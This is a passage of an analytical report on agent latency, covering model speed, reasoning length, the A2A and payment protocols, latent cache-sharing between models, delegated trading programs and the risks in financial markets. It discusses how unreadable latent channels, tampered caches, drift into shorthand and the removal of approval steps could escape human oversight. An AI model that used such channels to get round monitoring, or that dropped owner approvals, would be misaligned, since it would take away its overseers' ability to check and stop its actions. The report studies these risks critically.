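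Diffusion suits agents better than it suits human readers, since an agent usually needs the whole message before it can act. But a model with a high output speed can still be slow to answer. On the leaderboard, Mercury 2.5 takes 4.05 seconds to deliver 500 tokens, and the first token arrives after 3.62 seconds.

### Did speed cost quality? The case of Codex-Spark

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark in February 2026 for programmers who want to work with a model in real time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex that runs on Cerebras chips at over 1,000 tokens a second. It makes small edits by default and runs tests only when the user asks.

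Spark's loss of quality compared with the full model depended on the kind of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Spark scored 58.4 percent and the full model 77.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*. An older small model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, scored 46.1 percent. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Spark reached similar accuracy to the full model in two to three minutes instead of 15 to 17. OpenAI changed the model and the chip together, and the loss of quality came from the model's smaller size.

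OpenAI retired Spark after seven months. 新智元's *OpenAI关停史上最快模型* (2026) reported a post in which the head of Codex said that usage had kept falling and that OpenAI had clearly better models. Some developers replied that they had hardly used Spark, and one complained that even basic tasks such as reading logs quickly filled its memory for the conversation. Others said they would mainly miss its separate usage allowance, which they used when their main one ran out. These are a few posts on social media, but they suggest that many programmers preferred better answers to faster ones.

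Later models closed the quality gap, according to the vendors. In August 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, which it called up to 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras states that this is the ordinary model, with the same parameters, precision and reasoning settings. Spark's weaker results were therefore not an unavoidable consequence of fast hardware. However, the service opened only to selected customers, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. When OpenAI retired Spark in September, one well-known developer was still asking for a fast version of GPT-6.

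Whole tasks sped up less than token generation did. Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as preparing legal and financial documents, and found the fast version 5.6 times as quick as the standard one. If the fast version really generated tokens 14 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that about 12 percent of the original time went to something other than generating tokens. Cerebras also reports a speed-up of 6.9 times on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but that figure seems to come from a comparison with a competitor's model. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) gives 11 hours for Sol and 78 hours for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so part of the difference may come from how much each model writes.

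### How longer reasoning uses up the gain

A model that writes faster can also reason longer in the same time, and developers sell longer reasoning because it improves the answers. The leaderboard shows the effect for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which users can run at several reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Intelligence score | Tokens a second | Time to a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
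| Low | 35 | 61 | 10.8 s |
| Medium | 46 | 56 | 18.2 s |
| High | 50 | 65 | 94.1 s |
| Max | 55 | 74 | 328.5 s |

The model writes slightly faster at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, but its answer takes 30 times as long. The wait at the high setting implies about 5,500 hidden reasoning tokens. At 750 tokens a second, GPT-6.1 Sol would need about 9 seconds to reason that long and answer, close to the 10.8 seconds the low setting takes at ordinary speed. A user who switched from the low setting at ordinary speed to the high setting at 750 tokens a second would get a much better answer after almost the same wait.

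Kimi K2.6 running on Cerebras chips took 5.6 seconds to produce a reply with 500 visible tokens, according to VentureBeat. At 981 tokens a second, writing the visible part takes only half a second, so most of the rest was probably reasoning. The same reply took 163.7 seconds on the developer's own service.

Something similar has happened with prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that reasoning models can cost more overall despite costing less per token, because they write more tokens. Epoch AI also lists longer answers to benchmark questions among its published trends. Rising output speed will therefore shorten exchanges between agents only if their owners choose short reasoning over better answers. They may well choose short reasoning for routine messages, such as confirming an order.

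### What speed would a sub-second exchange need?

The time budget for an exchange gives the output speed that an agent needs to reply within one second:

> required output speed = tokens written ÷ (1 second − time to first token − tool time)

The table is for an agent that uses no tools. The longest reply has 100 visible tokens plus the 5,500 reasoning tokens from the example above.

| Tokens written | First token after 0.25 s | First token after 0.5 s | First token after 0.9 s |
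|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 133 a second | 200 a second | 1,000 a second |
| 500 | 667 a second | 1,000 a second | 5,000 a second |
| 5,600 | 7,467 a second | 11,200 a second | 56,000 a second |

For a short message without reasoning, 200 tokens a second is enough if the first token arrives within half a second. For a message that follows long reasoning, only the Taalas chip is fast enough, and it runs a model too weak for most such work.

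On the November 2026 leaderboard, Celeris-1 was the only model to deliver 500 tokens in less than a second, taking 0.90 seconds. With reasoning switched off, Nvidia's small Nemotron 3 Nano would also deliver a 100-token reply in just under a second. Celeris-1 is expensive for a small model. Valiopt, a company that compared several fast services, lists it at $6 per million output tokens, compared with $0.75 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on Cerebras chips.

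The leading models don't get that far, because their first token arrives too late. GPT-6 Astra takes 2.6 seconds to begin its answer at the low reasoning setting, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 takes 1.2. Generating text faster would shorten the part of this wait spent on reasoning. But GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller OpenAI model, takes 0.99 seconds to begin even with reasoning switched off, which leaves almost no time to write anything.

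That remaining delay depends on the provider's system as well as on the model. OpenAI says it halved the time to first token when it built Codex-Spark. In late 2024, Cerebras reported that Llama 3.1 405B produced its first token after 0.24 seconds and generated 969 tokens a second. At those speeds, a 500-token reply would have taken about 0.76 seconds. By the vendor's own figures, a large model could therefore already reply in under a second if it didn't stop to reason or look anything up.

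## Do direct agent protocols and non-text channels remove the delay?

Direct protocols remove some of the delay, mostly outside the model. An agent that calls another agent directly doesn't have to click through a website or wait for a person to fill in a form, but both models still read and write at their usual speed. Passing internal numbers instead of text reduces the models' own computation, but people can't read the messages, and so far researchers have shown the reduction mainly with small open models.

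### What the protocols do

An agent protocol is a shared message format that lets agents call tools or one another without a human interface in between. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects an agent to tools such as databases and file stores. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects agents to each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that an agent requesting work through A2A sees only a description of what the other agent offers and the progress of the work, not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans. An agent that receives a task through A2A will often use MCP to carry it out.

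Payment protocols cover a separate step. Coinbase's x402, from 2025, revives a web status code that had gone almost unused, 402 "Payment Required". A server answers a request with a price, the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the server delivers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from the same year, records the customer's permission to buy. The customer can approve each purchase by signing a particular shopping cart, or sign an instruction in advance, such as a price limit for concert tickets, so that the agent can buy while the customer is asleep.

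### One A2A task from start to finish

Suppose a planning agent needs a driving route from a mapping company's agent, an example adapted from Ghumare.

| Step | What happens | Does a person take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The planning agent fetches the other agent's "card", a file at a fixed web address that lists its skills, how to reach it and how to log in. | No |
| Request | It sends a message asking for a route to the airport without tolls. | No |
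| Reply | The mapping agent answers at once, or opens a task with its own number and starts work. | No |
| Missing information | The task pauses as "input required", for example because the departure time is missing. | Perhaps. The planning agent may know the answer. |
| Missing permission | The task pauses as "authorisation required", for example because the route costs money. | Often |
| Result | The task ends as completed and delivers the route. It can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected. | No |

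The two pauses are optional. According to A2A's *Life of a Task*, an agent can also reply with a single message, which completes the interaction without creating a task. The Model Context Protocol has a similar "input required" result in a draft extension for long tool calls.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes how a request for permission travels up the chain of agents that delegated the work until it reaches something, "ultimately someone", that can decide. The A2A specification deliberately leaves open what a granted permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY has an interest in pointing out this gap because it develops identity software to fill it. Still, an owner tired of interruptions could probably grant one broad permission, and the agents would never need to pause for that owner again.

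### Where the time goes

A protocol such as A2A saves little time because the model still has to write the same reasoning and reply. In the earlier example, at 70 tokens a second, that writing took 7.1 seconds of a 7.6-second exchange. Fetching the other agent's card can add a network trip of about 100 milliseconds.

The way an agent learns that a task has finished can add further delay. In A2A, the server can stream updates over an open connection or send a message to an address the client has registered, or the client can poll the server at regular intervals. A client that polls every ten seconds learns of the result five seconds late on average, a delay more than half as long as the exchange itself.

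The larger savings come from the steps around the model. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) follows an invented entrepreneur who sets up an online service. To register a web address, he has to search a site, create an account, choose a password, enter his contact and card details, and type in a code sent to his phone. He then does much the same with a cloud provider. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, who work at the startup Fewsats, argue that almost every such step assumes a human user. They give no measurements, and their claim that agents respond in milliseconds doesn't fit any of the language-model timings in the previous sections. Their list of obstacles is more convincing than their estimate of how fast agents would go without them.

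A small calculation shows which obstacle matters most. Suppose an agent needs 90 seconds to order a part through a supplier's website, and its owner takes five minutes to approve the order:

| | Website | Direct protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Owner approves | 390 s | 308 s |
| No approval | 90 s | 8 s |

The protocol alone cuts the time the order takes by about a fifth. Removing the five-minute approval too makes the order almost 50 times as fast as it was originally. But the approval is also the owner's chance to stop a wrong order, so most of the speedup comes from removing that chance.

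The number of organisations that work this way is unclear. Ghumare writes in a post that more than 150 organisations support A2A, but an organisation can support a protocol without sending any tasks through it. The post was published by the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over A2A in August 2026 and also hosts MCP. Reid and colleagues found that deliberate connections between agents were rare, and they had not yet seen any that linked different business functions through explicit protocols. When customer-service systems combined several agents, one usually handed the query to another once, and often only one agent was active at a time.

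### What is latent communication?

For each token a language model processes, every layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, along with two other lists called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine which tokens matter, then mixes in their values. The stored keys and values make up the key-value cache, or KV cache, which saves coding agents from reprocessing their history.

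Normally, one agent turns its internal state into text and the other turns the text back into an internal state. Latent communication skips the text. As *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains, copies of the same model can share compatible caches directly, while different models generally need a conversion. Such models may have different numbers of layers, split the same sentence into different tokens, and represent the same meaning with different numbers.

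### Cache-to-Cache

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to do the conversion. The sending and receiving models read the same question. The network matches up their tokens and layers, combines the sender's keys and values with the receiver's, and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A switch for each layer controls whether that layer uses the addition. Training adjusts only this network, not the two language models.

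The researchers timed the process with two very small models, of 0.5 and 0.6 billion parameters, on one GPU:

| | Text | Caches |
|---|---|---|
| Sender reads the question | 21 ms | 20 ms |
| Sender writes a message, or the network converts the cache | 1,312 ms | 90 ms |
| Receiver reads | 32 ms | 27 ms |
| Receiver writes the answer | 231 ms | 308 ms |
| Total | 1,596 ms | 445 ms |

When agents pass caches instead of text, the exchange crosses the reaction threshold. Nearly all the time saved comes from not writing an 80-token message. Speed-ups with three senders ranged from 1.5 to 14.4 times, and the largest came from a sender that often ignored instructions and took a very long time to write its messages.

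Accuracy also rose. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the receiver scored 35.5 percent alone, 41.0 percent with text from the other model and 42.9 percent with its cache. The sender's knowledge probably doesn't explain this gain, though. When Fu and colleagues replaced the sender with a copy of the receiver, the score still reached 42.2 percent. Across their four tests, the copy produced 85 to 90 percent of the improvement that the original sender's cache gave over the receiver alone.

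*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) checked this more directly by replacing the cache for a question with one from a different question, with zeros, or with random numbers. If the receiver uses the sender's information, a cache from the wrong question should hurt performance as much as no cache. In one case, zeros lowered performance by 14.7 points and the wrong cache by only 0.4, so the receiver benefited from having some cache but hardly from its content. The audit detected no transfer of question-specific information by the conversion network that Fu and colleagues released.

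### LatentMAS

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, LatentMAS, that avoids conversion by giving every agent the same model. The agents also reason without text. Instead of choosing a word at each step, an agent feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, with a small mathematical adjustment. After at most 80 steps, it passes its whole cache to the next agent, which continues from there. Only the last agent writes text.

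The LatentMAS experiments tested teams such as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver on nine sets of questions, using open models with up to 14 billion parameters. LatentMAS was on average about four times as fast as the same team writing text, and its accuracy was 2.8 to 4.6 percent higher. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 percent with LatentMAS and 53.3 percent with text, a difference of one problem. A single agent scored 50 percent but finished in 421 seconds, compared with 688 for LatentMAS and 2,808 for the text team.

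LatentMAS passed Cheng and colleagues' audit. When the receiving agent needed information that only the sender had, it answered correctly every time with the right cache and about a quarter of the time with an irrelevant one.

This method could save much more time than converting only the messages. In the 7.6-second exchange, sending the 100 visible tokens as a cache would save 1.4 seconds. If 40 to 80 latent steps could replace all 500 tokens, and each step took as long as generating one token, the exchange would take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. Nobody has shown that the leading models could reason as well this way as they do in text.

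### Caches that cross model families

The strongest 2026 follow-up is probably HeteroFold (Yun, Lim and colleagues, *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs*). With Cache-to-Cache, the receiver still has to read the question, but HeteroFold gives it a ready-made cache, even if the two models come from different developers. It matches tokens by where they end in the text, draws on three sender layers for each receiver layer, and converts the cached numbers with fixed formulas. Yun and colleagues tuned these formulas until the receiver's attention behaved much as it would after reading the text.

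With 32,000 tokens of context, moving a cache from Llama-3.1-8B to Ministral-3-14B was 10.7 times as fast as having Ministral process the text. Answer quality depended heavily on the pair of models. The table shows scores out of 100 for transfer from Llama to Ministral and for the most successful of the six directions.

| Test | Llama to Ministral, text | Llama to Ministral, cache | Ministral to Qwen, text | Ministral to Qwen, cache |
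|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on research papers | 45.6 | 21.6 | 43.1 | 42.0 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 64.6 | 39.0 | 56.1 | 52.7 |
| Questions on long passages | 83.3 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 75.6 |
| School mathematics | 94.7 | 72.3 | 90.1 | 89.2 |

The 10.7-fold speed-up therefore came from a pair that gave much worse answers with caches than with text. On a test of group decisions, agents from different model families did about as well with caches (30.6 percent correct after 15 rounds) as with text (29.2 percent).

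Other researchers report larger gains in different settings. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes a converter for cases where the sender has read something that the receiver has not. The converter was 6.8 times as fast as text overall and more accurate on four of five datasets. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) presents a method that needs no training and cuts the time to first token by up to 12.2 times. Training a separate converter for every pair of models quickly becomes impractical, since ten models would need up to 90 converters, one for each direction between each pair.

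### Why it stays within one owner's system

Latent communication requires access to the internal states of both models, so in practice an operator can use it only with open models or its own. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods, 12 of which assume that both agents run the same model. Developers of closed models generally sell access to text, not internal states, and A2A hides each agent's internals from the other by design. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI could still use latent communication among copies of its own model, for example between a coding agent and its subagents.

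Caches are also large. Liu gives a condition for when sending one pays off:

> time saved on writing and reading > set-up + cache size ÷ bandwidth + conversion + loading

Llama 3.1 8B caches 65,536 numbers for each token, or 131 kilobytes at two bytes each. A 1,000-token context takes up 131 megabytes as a cache but only a few kilobytes as text. Over a one-gigabit internet connection, sending that cache takes about a second, and sending one for 32,000 tokens takes over half a minute. On fast links inside a data centre, the same transfer can take well under a second. Compressing the cache shortens the transfer but may reduce accuracy.

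Trust is another obstacle between companies. Liu cites experiments in which checks on the visible text missed a tampered cache, and recommends treating a purely latent channel between organisations as an untrusted input. Digital signatures can show that a cache wasn't altered in transit, but not that a seemingly honest sender put nothing harmful into it.

### Why more readers wouldn't help

Agents that communicate through caches cross the reading threshold with the first message that somebody needs to check, even though latent messages contain no words. People can't read these messages at all, so their reading speed is zero, and adding more readers doesn't raise it.

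People would need a translation of the agents' latent thoughts, and Zou and colleagues include a "debug mode" that turns them into text. Writing that text takes time, although the agents need not wait for it if someone reads it later. Zou and colleagues estimate theoretically that text would need 377 tokens to express everything that one latent step of an 8-billion-parameter model can hold. At that rate, a full translation of 40 steps would fill about 11,000 words, or 48 minutes of reading. The useful content is probably much smaller, but a person who reads only that part has to trust the program that selects it.

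Liu suggests sending a short readable statement with the cache and cryptographically binding the two. This would give supervisors a record of what the sender claimed to send, but checking that the cache has the same meaning as the statement remains an unsolved research problem.

### Will agents drift into unreadable shorthand?

Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents can drift until humans can no longer understand it. Unlike in latent communication, the agents still write tokens, but they gradually stop using ordinary language. The warning is somewhat plausible because every token takes time and costs money, and another agent doesn't need polite or even grammatical sentences.

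In 2017, researchers at Facebook reported an early example from much simpler systems. When they trained two negotiating programs against each other, the programs' messages drifted away from normal English. The researchers prevented this by keeping one program fixed during that training. So drift can occur when training rewards only the outcome of a conversation and both sides change together.

Agents in ordinary use differ because their models' parameters don't change between messages. The agents could still settle on abbreviations within a long conversation, or learn them in a later round of training. Reid and colleagues present the drift as a risk but don't measure it, and none of the 2026 studies of latent communication tests whether the text agents write becomes harder to read over time.

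Engineers built the unreadable channels that exist now. Fu and colleagues cite GibberLink, a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents recognise each other as AI and switch from speech to a faster sound signal. Its developers programmed the switch, and although listeners can't understand the signal, software can decode it back into text. A2A likewise lets agents send raw data instead of text. For now, unreadable messages are better documented where owners choose such channels to save time than where agents invent their own language.

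## Can slow agents set faster programs to act for them?

Slow agents can set faster programs to act for them when they can express the job as a program or a set of rules. An agent that needs ten seconds to reach a decision can write a program that acts thousands of times a second, check on it now and then, and change it when something goes wrong. Two agents can therefore affect each other within milliseconds even if neither language model replies in under a second. Experiments, mostly in games, show that agents can write and adjust such programs. The claim that agents will make these programs more common, or change them more often, has so far been argued but not measured.

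A slow model can prepare for fast action in four ways:

| Approach | What acts while the slow model thinks | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated code | A program that the agent wrote or configured | Microseconds to milliseconds |
| Standing rules and limits | A program or a faster model that follows the rules | Depends on what applies them |
| Small models | A small model trained for routine cases | Roughly a quarter of a second to one second |
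| Guessing ahead | A fast model that starts the likely next step early | Somewhat less than the slow model needs |

### Delegated code

Delegated code is a program that an agent writes or configures and that then acts without further calls to the model. Its speed therefore depends on ordinary software and hardware.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested such programs in three games that keep moving while the model thinks. In Freeway the player crosses a road between moving cars, in Snake it eats apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it cooks soup with a partner. The game advances one step for every 8,000 tokens the model writes, whether or not it has chosen a move. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote a Python function that reads the state of the game and returns the next move. The table compares this program with three other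 setups: DeepSeek-V3 picking a move at every step without long reasoning, R1 planning the moves itself, and both models working together. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Game (medium difficulty) | Program written by R1 | V3 alone | R1 alone | V3 and R1 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Snake | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Overcooked | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

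The program did well in Freeway because the game is small enough to search every possible route. Snake has no such simple solution, and one of R1's programs looked only five moves ahead. In Overcooked, a program left its player standing with an onion when all the pots were full. One version of the program put onions into an empty pot first and another served finished soup first, so a player that switched between them kept changing tasks. R1 dates from early 2025 and newer models write much better code, so the low scores are probably out of date. Agents that often rewrite their programs could still have conflicts between versions.

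An agent can also adjust a program that already exists. In *Speculative Actions* (2025), Ye, Ahuja and colleagues had language models tune the Linux scheduler, the part of the operating system that decides which task runs next. The models adjusted one setting, the minimum time a task may run before another can replace it. A slow model changed it every 10 to 15 seconds, and a fast model changed it every second in between. Together they found the best value, 0.2 milliseconds, in about 13 seconds, while the slow model alone took about 200 seconds. The fast model alone settled on a worse value. At 0.2 milliseconds, the scheduler can switch tasks up to about 5,000 times a second on each processor core without involving a language model.

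This was one artificial workload on one machine, and mistakes were cheap because each new setting simply replaced the old one.

### A program that places 1,000 orders a second

Suppose an agent has written a trading program that places 1,000 orders a second, and the agent reviews it every 30 seconds:

> actions between reviews = actions per second × seconds between reviews = 1,000 × 30 = 30,000

The review takes time as well. If the agent needs 7.6 seconds to read, reason and reply, as in the earlier example of a single exchange, and the program goes wrong just after a review begins, the error continues for 30 + 7.6 seconds, or 37,600 orders. If a person needed ten minutes to notice the error, decide what to do and stop the program, the error would continue for 600,000 orders.

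| Change | Wrong orders in the worst case |
|---|---|
| None | 37,600 |
| The model replies in 1.0 second instead of 7.6 | 31,000 |
| The agent reviews every 10 seconds | 17,600 |
| The program stops itself after losing $20, at one cent per wrong order | 2,000 |

More frequent reviews help more here than a much faster model does, and a limit built into the program helps most. But the limit catches only errors that its author anticipated. An order that breaks an exchange rule but loses no money at first would not trigger it.

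Reviewing every order is also impractical. At ten words each, 30,000 orders come to 300,000 words, which would take a person 21 hours to read at Brysbaert's average speed. The same text is about 400,000 tokens, so the agent would normally read a summary computed by another program and would miss any error the summary left out.

### Standing rules for a faster model

Owners can also set rules in advance, such as a maximum price or a list of approved suppliers. A program can apply these rules in microseconds. If a rule requires some judgement, a fast model can apply it instead.

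*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 180 tasks from six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, scored from 0 to 100. While a model decides, the game continues with its last command. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per reply and scored 1.5. Jev, a model that only chooses from a list of options, took half a second and scored 13.5. When the researchers paused the games during each reply, GPT-6.1 Sol did better than Jev in five of the six kinds of game, so its lower score without pauses was due to its slow replies.

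The researchers then used GPT-6.1 Sol as a teacher between games. It studied Jev's failures, tried other moves from saved positions, and wrote short rules, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. Jev played the next games alone with these rules. After two rounds, its score rose to 24.2, a clear gain but still far from 100. Model fees totaled about $24.

Most of the improvement came from practice. When the teacher wrote rules only from records of failed games, the score stayed at about 13, but it reached 19.4 after one round in which both teacher and student tried out corrections. An agent can practice this way in a game because it can replay from a saved position, but it can't replay a market or take back a payment. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which makes their result weaker evidence for trading or purchasing than for games.

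The same rules, unchanged, raised the average scores of three other models. One small model's average rose from 12.2 to 25.1, mostly because of a single game. So rules can spread easily between agents, and mistakes could spread the same way. The paper warns that a fast model may apply a bad rule over and over before a person steps in.

### Small models for routine cases

Developers can train a small model to copy a large one's decisions, a method called distillation. The small model could then handle routine cases and leave the rest to the large one.

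In *LEAP* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the actions of a 32-billion-parameter model. The small model chose the same action as the large one in 2 to 25 percent of cases before training and 64 to 75 percent afterwards. If steps were independent, even a 75 percent match rate would mean matching ten actions in a row about 6 percent of the time. The small model would therefore often take a different path on a long task, though a different action can still be correct.

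The small model also did worse on tasks unlike those it was trained on. On one set of planning tasks, agreement was 82 percent for action sequences that had appeared in training and 65 percent for new ones. When the researchers moved a trained model to a different set, agreement fell to between 23 and 30 percent. This supports using small models for routine work, provided the system can detect cases that aren't routine. Xu and colleagues didn't test that division of labour, because in their system the large model checks every action.

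Training can also teach a small model how long to think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on games that keep moving, gradually increasing the speed. They also showed it new positions while it was still reasoning. The table gives the results for a version of Frogger that the models had not trained on, when a step lasts only 50 tokens.

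| Training | Won | Lost through a bad move | Lost by acting too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait for the model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Moving games, with reasoning cut off at a fixed length | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Moving games that gradually speed up, with new positions shown during reasoning | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

At an ordinary 70 tokens a second, 50 tokens take 0.7 seconds. Among these experiments, this is the strongest sign that a language model can reason briefly and still act within a second. But the researchers tested only one model, in two-dimensional games, and measured time in tokens, which leaves out the delay before the first token.

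In competition, speed also matters relative to the other agents. *ROAR* (2026) tested models in multiplayer shooter games and found that all of them scored lower on average when the game didn't wait for them. But two small models, which had been weaker when players took turns, kept or slightly improved their scores in competitive and mixed games. Agents that compete directly may therefore have a reason to choose a faster, less capable model.

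### Running a fast and a slow model together

The last column of the first results table shows results for AgileThinker, the system Wen and colleagues built. Its slow model reasons across several steps of the game. At each step, its fast model chooses a move based on the latest position and the slow model's unfinished reasoning. The fast model can therefore use part of a plan before the plan is complete, and correct it if the position has changed.

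The pair also beat either model alone when the researchers used a real clock, scoring 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked. But the clock allowed six minutes per step, so the result supports combining the two models without showing that the pair can react within a second. The method also needs access to the slow model's reasoning, which the main commercial providers don't share.

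### Guessing the next action

A fast model can also guess what the slow one will do, so that the next step can start early. In Ye and colleagues' chess test, a fast version of GPT-5 guesses the current player's move while that player is still thinking, and the opponent starts working on replies to the guessed moves. If a guess is right, the reply is already under way. If not, the system discards that work. Speculative decoding works similarly, but it guesses the next tokens instead of whole actions.

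With three guesses per turn, one of them was right 54.7 percent of the time, and games took 19.5 percent less time. In a simulated online shop, the fast models correctly predicted 22 to 38 percent of the agent's requests to other programs. For long tasks, the saving from guessing one step ahead has an upper limit:

> largest share of time saved = *p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

Here *p* is the chance that a guess is right. For the chess games the limit is 0.547 ÷ 1.547, or 35 percent. Even perfect guesses can't save more than half, because after a correct guess the next step has already begun, leaving no waiting time to guess the one after it. The measured saving is smaller partly because guessing takes time.

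Guessing several steps ahead can save more time. Xu and colleagues had their small model propose the next two or three actions, which the large model checked at the same time. Whole tasks ran 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast. A customer-service task that took about three minutes would still take nearly two. Larger guessing models agreed with the large model more often on some tasks, but the tasks sometimes ran no faster because each guess took longer.

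Experience can improve the guesses. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), Li, Ye and colleagues gave the guessing model records of earlier tasks and of its own mistakes. Its accuracy rose from 16 to 40 percent in a simulated household, where the same sequences often recur, but only from 13 to 20 percent in customer service.

Starting early is safe only if the system can undo a wrong guess. Li and colleagues therefore allow only actions that change nothing, such as reading a page. An agent can look up a price before it has decided to buy, but it can't safely pay before then. Guessing ahead saves more time on preparation than on irreversible steps, and the slow model still makes every decision.

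### Is this just ordinary automation?

A sceptic could say that none of this is an ecosystem of language-model agents. For many years, stock traders have used programs that act in microseconds, and Johnson's team found thousands of sudden price moves that happened before such agents existed. In the trading example, the agent does nothing for most of each 30 seconds. If two trading programs push a price down together, no language model takes part in the exchange.

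The objection is right about what happens within any one second, but agents could change what happens over hours and days. Writing or changing such a program used to require a programmer. If an agent can do both in minutes for a few dollars or less, many more people and companies could run these programs and revise them many times a day. More programs would then interact, and people would have less time to learn how one set behaves before the next replaces it.

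Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino make a similar prediction. They expect agents to find online services, write code to use them, and repair that code when a service changes, all without human help. Their paper describes this possibility but doesn't test it. The parts of the reply have very different support:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents can write programs that act without them | Shown in simple games, with weak results in harder ones (Wen and colleagues) |
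| Agents can adjust a running program quickly and cheaply | One test, which took 13 seconds and cost 0.17 cents (Ye and colleagues) |
| Agents can write rules that improve a faster model | Shown in games that the agent could replay (Pan and colleagues) |
| Agents increase the number of such programs | Predicted, but apparently not measured |
| Agents make such programs change more often | Apparently not measured outside experiments |
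| More frequent changes make the whole system less stable | Untested |

Frequent revision could also make programs safer. An agent that reviews its program every 30 seconds can correct a fault sooner than a programmer who looks once a day. Frequent revision is more dangerous if many agents use the same model, notice the same signal and revise their programs in the same direction at once. Rules transfer easily between models, which makes such similarity plausible, but none of these experiments ran several agents' programs in one market.

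## Will financial markets be the first domain?

Financial markets are probably where language-model agents will first do harm faster than people can stop it, because hundreds of agents can sell the same stock within a few minutes, even without high-speed trading. The evidence so far comes from simulations, and large financial firms still use agents mostly to support human decisions.

### Why finance is the leading candidate

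An order to buy or sell shares is a short electronic message, and an exchange can match it without anyone's approval. Traders also pay for speed, because whoever first notices an outdated price takes the profit. In high-frequency trading, programs place orders within microseconds. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that algorithms based on machine learning account for 60 to 70 percent of US share trading.

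Language models are far too slow to compete with these programs. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, compare typical decision times:

| Kind of trading | Time per decision |
|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | under 0.0001 seconds |
| Other algorithmic trading | under 0.1 seconds |
| Trading within the day | about 1 second |
| Trading over days | about 10 seconds |
| TradingAgents | over 240 seconds |

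TradingAgents is a popular open-source design in which agents playing analysts, researchers and risk managers debate before a trade. In a test of five runs with its smallest model and shortest reasoning, the median run took long enough for a high-frequency program to act more than two million times. A single fast model that reads a headline and answers with an order might need only a second, but that is still 10,000 times as long as a high-frequency decision takes.

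### Where language models do trade

Language models are more useful where understanding the news matters more than reacting first. Of the 15 academic trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 14 used news and 12 used company filings. Crypto markets also suit language models, because transactions take seconds to confirm and an agent needs only a digital key to sign one. In prediction markets, where people bet on events, a model can estimate how likely an event is and compare that with the price.

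By September 2026 the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents can trade. That number doesn't show how much money the agents manage or how often they trade. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* reports that on the prediction market Polymarket, bots run 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts and AI agents operate over 30 percent of wallets. These figures are second-hand, and some of the "agents" may be ordinary programs without a language model.

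That commentary describes a trading platform that its writer, a hydrologist who had never traded, built in six days with Claude Code. A language model reads the news and estimates probabilities, while ordinary code chooses the size of each bet and sends the orders. This is only one case, but it supports the prediction that agents will let many more people run automated trading programs.

Professional firms are more cautious. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, published a survey in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80 percent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). In St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026), human traders said the risk of rogue agents and the value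 of personal relationships would protect their jobs for a while. They have an interest in believing this, but the survey results are consistent with it.

Existing research provides little evidence on whether the agents make money. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found 80 systems whose own trading decisions researchers had tested, but only 47 of these tests included explicit transaction costs.

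### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, a large selling program sold to high-frequency traders, who then traded what they had bought among themselves. US share prices fell about 9 percent, erasing nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. Prices recovered within the hour, but anyone who had sold near the bottom still bore the loss.

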